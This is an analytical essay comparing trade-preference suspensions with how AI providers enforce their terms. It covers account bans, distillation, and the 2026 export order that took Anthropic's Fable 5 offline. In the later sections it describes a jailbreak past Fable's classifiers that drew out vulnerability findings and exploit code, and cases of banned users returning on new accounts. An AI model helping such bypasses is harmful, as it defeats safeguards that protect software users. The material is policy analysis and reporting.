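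Sri Lanka stood to lose more, since it sold the EU about €1.2 billion of goods under GSP+ in 2008. The Commission offered to delay the suspension for six months if the government committed in writing to fifteen reforms. The government called this interference and refused. Sri Lanka fell back to the standard level of preferences, which cuts the tariff on clothes by a fifth, so its clothes tariff rose from zero to 9.6 percent. President Rajapaksa stayed in office until he lost the January 2015 election. His successor's government applied to rejoin GSP+ in 2016 and succeeded the next year.

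The change of government explains Sri Lanka's reforms better than the suspension does. The suspension may still have influenced which reforms the new government chose and how soon it made them. Sri Lanka still values the scheme enough that its government plans to reapply under the new EU rules, according to Daily FT's *Govt. to reapply for GSP+ under EU’s new 10-year framework*.

Cambodia's penalty was small compared with what the EU demanded. The withdrawal covered about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth around €1 billion a year. A 12 percent tariff on those exports comes to roughly €120 million, or about half a percent of national income. That is well below the average cost of even the failed sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data. During the review, the government released the opposition leader Kem Sokha from house arrest and amended its law on trade unions, neither of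 which endangered Prime Minister Hun Sen's hold on power. Lifting the ban on Kem Sokha's party might have done so, and the government refused. In 2023 the authorities kept the strongest remaining opposition party off the ballot.

### What the American cases add

The United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences after the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people in April 2013. The suspension did little economic harm because American GSP did not cover most clothes. It affected about $35 million of Bangladesh's nearly $5 billion in yearly exports to the United States.

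Bangladesh nevertheless changed its labour law, and safety improved in many factories. Two other pressures probably mattered more. The EU admitted Bangladeshi clothes duty-free and could have ended that access, which would have cost Bangladesh much more. More than a hundred clothing brands, most of them European, also signed a binding agreement with unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Engineers inspected over 1,500 factories under the Accord, and a factory that refused to make repairs lost the orders of every brand that had signed.

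The Accord is the closest match here to a developer that disciplines its customers. Its demands were specific, such as adding fire doors or strengthening columns, and engineers could check whether the owner had met them. The penalty fell on the firm that refused, and few owners could replace so many buyers at once. Brands also helped arrange money for repairs, which lowered C. The effect of the threat is difficult to separate from that of the money and the engineers' advice.

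Eswatini, then called Swaziland, is the strongest evidence that suspending trade preferences can push a government to reform. It lost its AGOA preferences after failing to meet American demands on freedom of association. It then amended its laws on unions, terrorism and public order, and regained the preferences three years after losing them. King Mswati III held power throughout, so a change of government can't explain the reforms. But the ILO had been pressing for some of the same changes, and may have contributed to them.

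Madagascar regained AGOA after holding elections in late 2013, but foreign donors had also cut aid and neighbouring countries had mediated the transition. In Gabon, the general who led the 2023 coup won a presidential election in April 2025, and the country returned to AGOA on January 1, 2026, according to a White House proclamation. The loss of AGOA probably had little to do with Gabon's election, because the country mainly exports oil and minerals and its new ruler had promised soon after the coup to hold elections.

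### Threats did better than withdrawals

Governments often make reforms while suspension is still only a threat. In 2008 the EU opened an investigation into El Salvador, whose supreme court had found part of an ILO convention on unions unconstitutional. El Salvador amended its constitution the next year and kept its preferences. In 2021 the European Parliament urged the Commission to consider suspending Sri Lanka's preferences again over its anti-terrorism law. Sri Lanka amended the law in 2022 without losing its preferences, though critics thought the amendments were too weak.

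Kimberly Ann Elliott examined the labour reviews under American GSP in *Preferences for Workers?* (1998). She judged that the pressure had contributed to at least modest improvements in 15 cases, just under half of the total. That is a good record for a penalty that affected a limited range of goods. In the labour disputes Drezner studied, too, only threats had worked.

The disputes that led to a penalty may have been harder to resolve from the start. Nicaragua lost its GSP benefits over labour rights in 1987, when the United States was arming rebels against its government, and had little reason to think better labour laws would repair relations. A comparison of threats and suspensions is therefore partly a comparison of friendly and hostile governments.

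A dispute over used clothes gives a cleaner comparison, because four neighbours faced much the same threat. Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda planned to phase out imports of second-hand clothing to protect their own industries. American exporters of used clothes complained in 2017, and the US government threatened the four countries' AGOA benefits. Kenya, which sold the United States several hundred million dollars' worth of clothes a year, backed down first, and Tanzania and Uganda followed. Rwanda refused, and in 2018 it lost duty-free access for its clothing exports, worth about $1.5 million a year.

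Three of the four threats worked, but a list of suspensions would leave those out and include only Rwanda. The case also supports the critics' worry that the power to revoke access could be used for other purposes, because a scheme meant to help poor countries develop was used here to protect American exporters of old clothes.

Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci looked for that problem in the American GSP from 1986 to 2013, in *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home* (2019). They found that labour rights, the published condition, influenced which countries kept their benefits, and that competition from imports did not distort those decisions. But the government ignored labour rights when it decided which products would stay duty-free, and those decisions had the greatest economic effect.

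In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied trade agreements across a larger sample of 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. She measured repression on a scale that covers murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and separated agreements that merely encourage respect for human rights from those that make trade benefits depend on it. Countries that belonged to agreements with this condition tended to be less repressive afterwards, while belonging to the other kind made little difference. This suggests that an enforceable condition can reduce repression more than a declaration can, even if the party granting the benefits rarely enforces it.

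But governments that already planned to behave better may have been more willing to sign. Spilker and Böhmelt tested this in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited* (2013) and found that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for which countries join such agreements. In *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), Moonhawk Kim found that countries improved their labour protections before signing trade agreements with the United States. A study that only measures changes after signature would miss those reforms, which fit the earlier argument for granting a benefit only after an inspection.

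### Workers who broke no rule

Tariffs fall on exporters and their employees, who usually had no part in the abuse. Ethiopia's government, for example, warned that losing AGOA would affect more than 200,000 low-income families, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026). Most of the affected workers were women. The government had a reason to give a high number, but several foreign companies did close their factories or leave after the suspension.

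The African Union brokered a peace agreement that formally ended the fighting in Tigray in November 2022, after heavy losses on both sides. There is little sign that tariffs on clothes hastened the agreement. Ethiopia was still suspended three years later, possibly because of continuing human rights concerns. The workers' losses began quickly, and the government still has no clear date or test for regaining access. Even if the United States restored access now, persuading the companies to return could take years.

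Suspension can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When a garment factory closes, its workers lose their jobs and the chance to form a union there. The EU tries to limit this harm by suspending preferences for only some products, as it did with Cambodia, and by studying the economic effects beforehand. But the pressure on a ruler comes largely from the damage to exporters, so a ruler can often ignore a measure that spares them. The Accord avoided much of this problem by targeting individual factories, though employees of the factories it excluded could still lose their jobs.

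Revoking a deployer's API access has similar side effects. If a developer cuts off a start-up that hasn't built age checks into its tutoring app, the schools that bought the app lose it, including those that check their pupils' ages themselves.

### Other buyers

Eswatini's clothing makers partly replaced their American customers with South African ones, while Belarus could rely on Russia. Cambodia signed a trade agreement with China two months after the EU raised tariffs on Cambodian goods, and the agreement took effect in 2022. Belarus and Cambodia already had close relations with these partners before the EU withdrew their preferences, and those relations made it easier to refuse the EU's demands.

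China now offers much of Africa an alternative to American trade preferences. Around the time AGOA lapsed, China extended duty-free access to the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, according to allAfrica's *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy* (2026). CSIS's *Retooling U.S. Trade to Meet the China Challenge* notes that China was also the leading trading partner of more than 120 developing countries when American GSP lapsed.

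These figures overstate how easily a country can switch. China makes enormous quantities of clothes, so a garment factory in Ethiopia would struggle to find buyers there even with a zero tariff, whereas an exporter of copper or oil would have a much easier time. Ethiopia also kept its duty-free access to the EU, but its factories still closed, perhaps because they had been set up to supply American brands and because of the war.

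South Africa may be the next test. It accounted for about half of the $8.23 billion exported under AGOA in 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW. Members of Congress have urged Trump to exclude it, and in December 2025 his trade representative called it a "unique problem". The September extension left the rules unchanged, so the president still decides whether South Africa is eligible. Its exporters have good reason to look for other customers now, whether or not their government changes anything Washington dislikes.

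## How providers enforce their terms against companies that use their models

Developers already make access to frontier models conditional on good behaviour, through usage policies and contracts that they write and enforce themselves. Anthropic, for example, closed an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. By contrast, the EU's procedure for suspending trade preferences can take 18 months.

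### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn someone it suspects of breaking its rules, or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI has a similar range of penalties and considers how serious the violation was and whether it was the first, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. A warning from OpenAI can include instructions and a deadline, and a user who keeps breaking the rules may lose their account permanently.

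Businesses that build on an API also accept a contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic must describe a serious breach and give the customer 30 days to fix it before ending the contract over it. This is close to the threat in the example of the tutoring start-up without age checks. But Anthropic can also suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking the rules. It then promises only reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access after the problem is fixed, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

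The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also gives customers 30 days to fix a serious breach, but lets OpenAI suspend access sooner. If one of a customer's users causes the problem, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user, so the others keep their access. A customer that loses its contract over a breach must immediately pay the rest of its minimum spending commitment.

Both contracts give customers some assurance that fixing a breach should restore access. Anthropic's offers less, since Anthropic can end any customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's lists only a breach or the end of the customer's business as grounds for ending the contract early, though OpenAI can decline to renew. A customer that thinks Anthropic has suspended it by mistake must normally spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute before going to arbitration. A small company could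 go out of business in that time unless a court stepped in.

### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of banned accounts, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and later in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
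| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have gained users or improved its detection, or a few operators may have opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic described bans the same way in January and July 2026, so a change in what the figures cover can't explain the rise. Older figures may cover fewer kinds of violation, however. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy, and by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its list of supported regions.

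Appeals against Anthropic's bans now succeed more often. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, or 3.3 percent of the appeals it received, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, or 10.6 percent. These reversals are evidence about f, the chance that a user who follows the rules loses access anyway. They amount to only 0.4 percent of all bans, but most banned users never appealed, and some of their bans may have been mistakes too. Calculating f would also require the number of users who followed the rules, which Anthropic doesn't report with the bans.

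Anthropic's ban totals don't separate companies from individuals or give the reasons for the bans, so someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who wrote ransomware. Anthropic also doesn't report what banned users did next, so the figures can't show whether anyone changed their behaviour or moved to another model.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 referrals to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for banned accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but does not say how many accounts were involved.

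European law requires some further figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company recorded warnings in the same category as suspensions. The data are therefore nearly useless for studying coercion, because they don't distinguish users who behaved after a warning from users who lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chat service, Claude.ai, so it leaves out the companies that use the API. ChatGPT must meet stricter European rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. But the EU's standard reporting forms don't cover what users did after a provider acted, only the provider's actions.

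### Anonymous accounts and named customers

Banned users often return by other routes. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. It also used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of accounts probably run from China, where it doesn't offer its service. OpenAI didn't say whether the operators had returned, but noted that such operations also rely on Chinese open-weight models.

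In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had previously banned the shooter from ChatGPT, but the shooter got around the ban with a second account, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had a system for spotting returning violators but found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It promised to improve the system. The letter doesn't establish that the second account contributed to the killings, but the case shows that a provider can learn little from a closed account about what its owner does next.

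In the simple model, a banned user's best substitute may be another account with the same provider. Suppose S is then 9.5, because the user loses only some time and their saved conversations. With the other values from the original example, the threatened loss is 0.3 × (10 − 9.5) = 0.15, far below the cost of complying, which is 1, so the threat of a ban gives the user little reason to change. Bans can still slow such users down, and an attacker who has to keep replacing accounts may make mistakes or give up.

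A provider can put pressure on an identified deployer under contract much more easily than on an anonymous user. The deployer has customers who will notice if its product stops working, and it can't quietly sign up again under another name. The provider also knows where to send a warning, and can often look at the product to check whether the deployer has fixed the problem. Providers have published very little about ordinary enforcement against deployers, so much of the evidence comes from older technology platforms.

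### Apple and Facebook in January 2019

Apple gives companies a certificate that lets them install internal apps on their employees' iPhones without the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. Facebook paid users, including teenagers, $20 a month for access to their phone and web activity, as Engadget (2019) reported.

After the news site TechCrunch exposed the programme, Apple revoked the certificate, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). This disabled both the research app and the internal apps that Facebook's staff used every day. Employees were angry and said they couldn't do their work, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). The public versions of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp kept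 working. Facebook had its certificate back on January 31, a day after news of the revocation broke. Google had also misused its enterprise certificate, and Apple blocked and restored Google's internal apps in the same week, according to Meyer's *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (2019).

Revoking the certificate stopped the research app immediately, because the app couldn't run on iPhones without it. The effect on Facebook's choices is less clear. Within hours of TechCrunch's report, and at about the same time as Apple acted, Facebook announced that it was ending the iPhone programme, so bad publicity might have been enough. Facebook kept the Android version running for several more weeks. Later that year it launched a new paid research app, which was open only to adults, whereas the earlier one had recruited teenagers. The new app ran on Android, which Apple didn't control.

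An earlier, milder penalty had achieved less. In August 2018 Facebook withdrew Onavo Protect, another app that collected data about people's phone use, from the App Store after Apple said it broke the rules. Facebook Research was already collecting similar data outside the store, and continued for five more months. Apple acted against it only after journalists found the breach. The revocation was fast, narrow and easy to reverse, but Apple's ability to detect breaches (d in the model) seems to have been poor.

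### Facebook's own developers

Facebook also sent data to outside developers, thousands of whom used it to build apps. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and on their Facebook friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

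When the Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the quiz and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. It didn't suspend Cambridge Analytica until March 2018, just before the New York Times and the Observer reported that copies still existed. By then, cutting off access did little, because Facebook couldn't recall data that had already left its servers. An AI developer likewise can't recall answers that a customer has saved.

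Facebook became much stricter after the scandal. By September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. But many of these apps were still being tested before release, and Facebook suspended others because their developers hadn't answered its questions. Like Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans, the total is weak evidence of how many developers had been misusing data or whether they stopped.

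The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, alleged in 2019 that how severely and how quickly Facebook punished developers for breaking its rules depended partly on how much money they brought in. In the model, this means that r was lowest for Facebook's most valuable partners. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, and the settlement required it to cut off developers that failed to certify that they were following its rules. AI developers may also be tempted to treat their largest customers leniently, because those customers bring in the most revenue. Those customers may also reach the most people, so a breach by one of them could do the most harm.

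Facebook could also act quickly when it had a commercial reason. In January 2013 its rival Twitter launched Vine, a video app, and the same day Facebook blocked Vine from Facebook's friend-finding feature. Internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision.

### Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic's two best-known cut-offs of named companies in 2025 were also about competition. Windsurf made a popular coding tool that ran on several developers' models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity that Windsurf relied on to offer Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and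 wanted to save it for lasting partners.

Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. Its sale to OpenAI fell through in July for other reasons. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that its users had full access to Claude again, about six weeks after losing it.

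At the end of July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had been using Claude's API to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also been using its coding tool and that this broke its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice. It released GPT-5 about a week later, so the cut-off didn't stop it from competing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and in August the two companies published the results of tests on each other's models.

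These cases show that a developer will cut off a well-known company, at least when that company is a rival or may soon belong to one. They are poor evidence that it would do the same to a profitable customer over safety. The Windsurf case also shows that f can rise for reasons unrelated to safety, since Anthropic hadn't accused the company of misusing Claude. The risk of losing access without being accused of misuse gives other deployers a reason to keep a second supplier.

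### Chinese owners and copied models

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if firms based in China or other unsupported regions own more than 50 percent of them, directly or indirectly. The rule covers foreign subsidiaries and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, and Anthropic wanted to close that loophole. It argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with intelligence agencies, and that the companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development.

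This rule has almost no coercive effect, because a subsidiary can comply only by changing owners, not by testing its product or reporting incidents. The rule is meant to deny Claude to a group of companies, so it should be judged by whether they lost the capability. The Decoder doubted that it would matter much in China for the time being, since Chinese companies already had strong models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which at least shows that a developer will sometimes accept a large loss to enforce a rule.

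Some of the excluded companies seem to have kept using American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build rival models.

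How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

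If the official is right, distillation undermines the threat of revocation by letting a target use the sender's model to improve its substitute, which it would normally have to spend its own money to do. Every month of access then raises S, and if the target releases the copied model with open weights, S rises for other targets too.

OpenAI tightened its rules in November. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from using its models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even if somebody else trains it. Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's sales. Enforcement will depend largely on whether OpenAI can find out who its customers really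 are.

### Figures that would show a change in conduct

Suppose a developer warns 100 companies whose products break its rules. Sixty fix their products. Another 25 leave before the deadline; 5 of them drop the offending feature and 20 run it unchanged on another model. The developer suspends the remaining 15. Five of them then fix their products and return, and 10 move to another model without changing anything.

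All 100 breaches have ended on the developer's own servers, but only 70 of the companies have changed their conduct. The other 30 are continuing it with another supplier. Today's reports would show at most 15 suspensions and would not show that these involved companies.

To show which of these things had happened, a provider would have to publish figures from the kind of warning record described earlier, counting businesses separately from individuals. It would also have to follow the same customers for perhaps six months and count how many broke the rule again or left. For anonymous users, it could publish the share of new bans that it can link to someone it had banned before. This would be a minimum estimate of how many came back, since it would miss people who hid their identity successfully.

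A provider can't see what a customer does on a rival's model, but an outside auditor could inspect the customer's product. If the tutoring start-up moved to another provider, the auditor could open the app and see whether it now checked users' ages. For uses that leave no public trace, such as writing malware, providers would have to compare records with one another. That raises privacy problems and could help them coordinate against a competitor.

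A provider could also compare customers just above and just below its threshold for sending a warning. If its software scores each customer's suspicious activity from 0 to 100 and sends a warning at 80, customers who score 79 and 81 should be very similar. If the warned customers broke the rules much less often over the following months, the warning was probably the reason. Some of them would have left the provider, though, so the auditor would have to check their products before counting them as reformed.

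## The American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the American government barred Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic is the sender when it closes a customer's account, but here it was the target, and it stood to lose its market for the two models rather than access to another company's models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the American government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

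### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5, which was for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help an attacker. Anthropic set them strictly enough that they would also block many harmless requests, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

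Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

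On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take them down. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, wherever that person was. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline, while its other models kept working.

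### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the next day that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined, Tom's Hardware reported.

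Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing new ones.

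Outside experts who commented mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found that the reported capabilities were not cutting-edge.

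Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the government had evidence it didn't share.

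The two sides also disagree about how the request was made. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic received a demand and didn't meet it. Ninety minutes may be enough to switch off a model, but it is hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, so the choice between fixing and withdrawing the model was in effect a demand to withdraw it. Some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so in the simple model C would have been too high for any threat to outweigh.

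The government may have had other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. The administration was also fighting Anthropic over military use of its models.

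The quick removal of the telecommunications firm suggests that Anthropic would grant a narrow request without a formal order. The June demand was much larger, and it did not enforce any existing commitment. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. No published rule specified what kind of jailbreak would require a recall. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a government can impose new demands on a developer than about whether it can make one keep its promises.

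### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On June 26 Lutnick gave partial approval. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list covered over a hundred American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", and Fable stayed offline.

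He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access on July 1 but was still negotiating to bring Mythos back to more of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have worried about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. Like the targets in Drezner's environmental disputes that gave in only once sanctions began, Anthropic refused to yield to a threat that no American government had carried out before, then made concessions once the government carried it out.

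### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic published a list of commitments to the government when it announced Fable's return. It called them a mix of existing work and new proposals but did not label each one. Its wording, and what it had said before, suggest roughly this division:

| | Already in place | Added or promised after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported technique | Classifiers that also blocked many harmless requests | A classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests |
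| Testing before release | Nearly two years of testing with the government, including weeks of work on Fable's safeguards | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working beside the testers |
| Sharing findings | Published reports on misuse | Prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and misuse reports before publication |
| Joint research | Some security work with government partners | Dedicated teams and a "significant" share of computing power |

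The classifier is the most definite concession, because Anthropic built it in response to Amazon's report and others can test whether it works. The other promises have no amounts or deadlines. Anthropic would probably have made some of them anyway, since it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind President Trump's June 2 executive order, which called for voluntary testing before release.

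Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would rate each jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have been arguing about the same question.

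### Whether Fable became safer

After the order, Anthropic tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other people can repeat the test, and the result is consistent with what Moussouris and CyberScoop said.

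If the finding is right, the order achieved almost nothing as incapacitation, at least for the behaviour Amazon reported, because an attacker could have used any of these other models during those eighteen days. The new classifier has the same weakness, because when it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests from honest users. Suppose ten in every million requests use Amazon's technique, and the classifier wrongly stops one harmless request in a thousand. Of every million requests, it would block about ten attempts to use the technique and about a thousand harmless requests. Anthropic hasn't published the real rates, but attacks are rare compared with ordinary coding, so even a small error rate affects many more programmers than attackers.

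The government could reply that it was worried about the next jailbreak. Fable shares Mythos's abilities, so a broader bypass could have given the public abilities that no weaker model offers. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that such jailbreaks were coming soon. Earlier testing and faster sharing of findings would reduce that risk much more than a classifier aimed at one technique. Any gain in safety therefore probably came from the vaguer promises, and outsiders can't yet tell how far Anthropic has carried them out.

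This possible gain came with a definite loss. Glasswing's members were using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they went without it for at least two weeks. The jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, and Mythos already had fewer safeguards, so shutting out its vetted users did little about the reported problem. It did give the government more say over who those users were. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Anthropic's Glasswing list and the list for OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme both needed government approval.

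### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used export law, which normally governs sensitive goods, software and technical information sent abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain exports from then on. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler told Congress that other departments didn't have to review the June letter either. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The breadth of the June letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

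The order reached people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers people on temporary work visas, so Anthropic risked locking some of its own researchers out of the model they were supposed to fix.

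Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for an order that also shut out Canadians. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the law requires for the first power, and what evidence he had for using the second. Their questions are in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

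A more basic dispute is over what, if anything, is exported when someone abroad uses the model. A user in Toronto sends Fable a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it.

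The government has two possible answers. One is that if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, then letting it use Fable might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The same reasoning suggests that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn ordinary use into an export.

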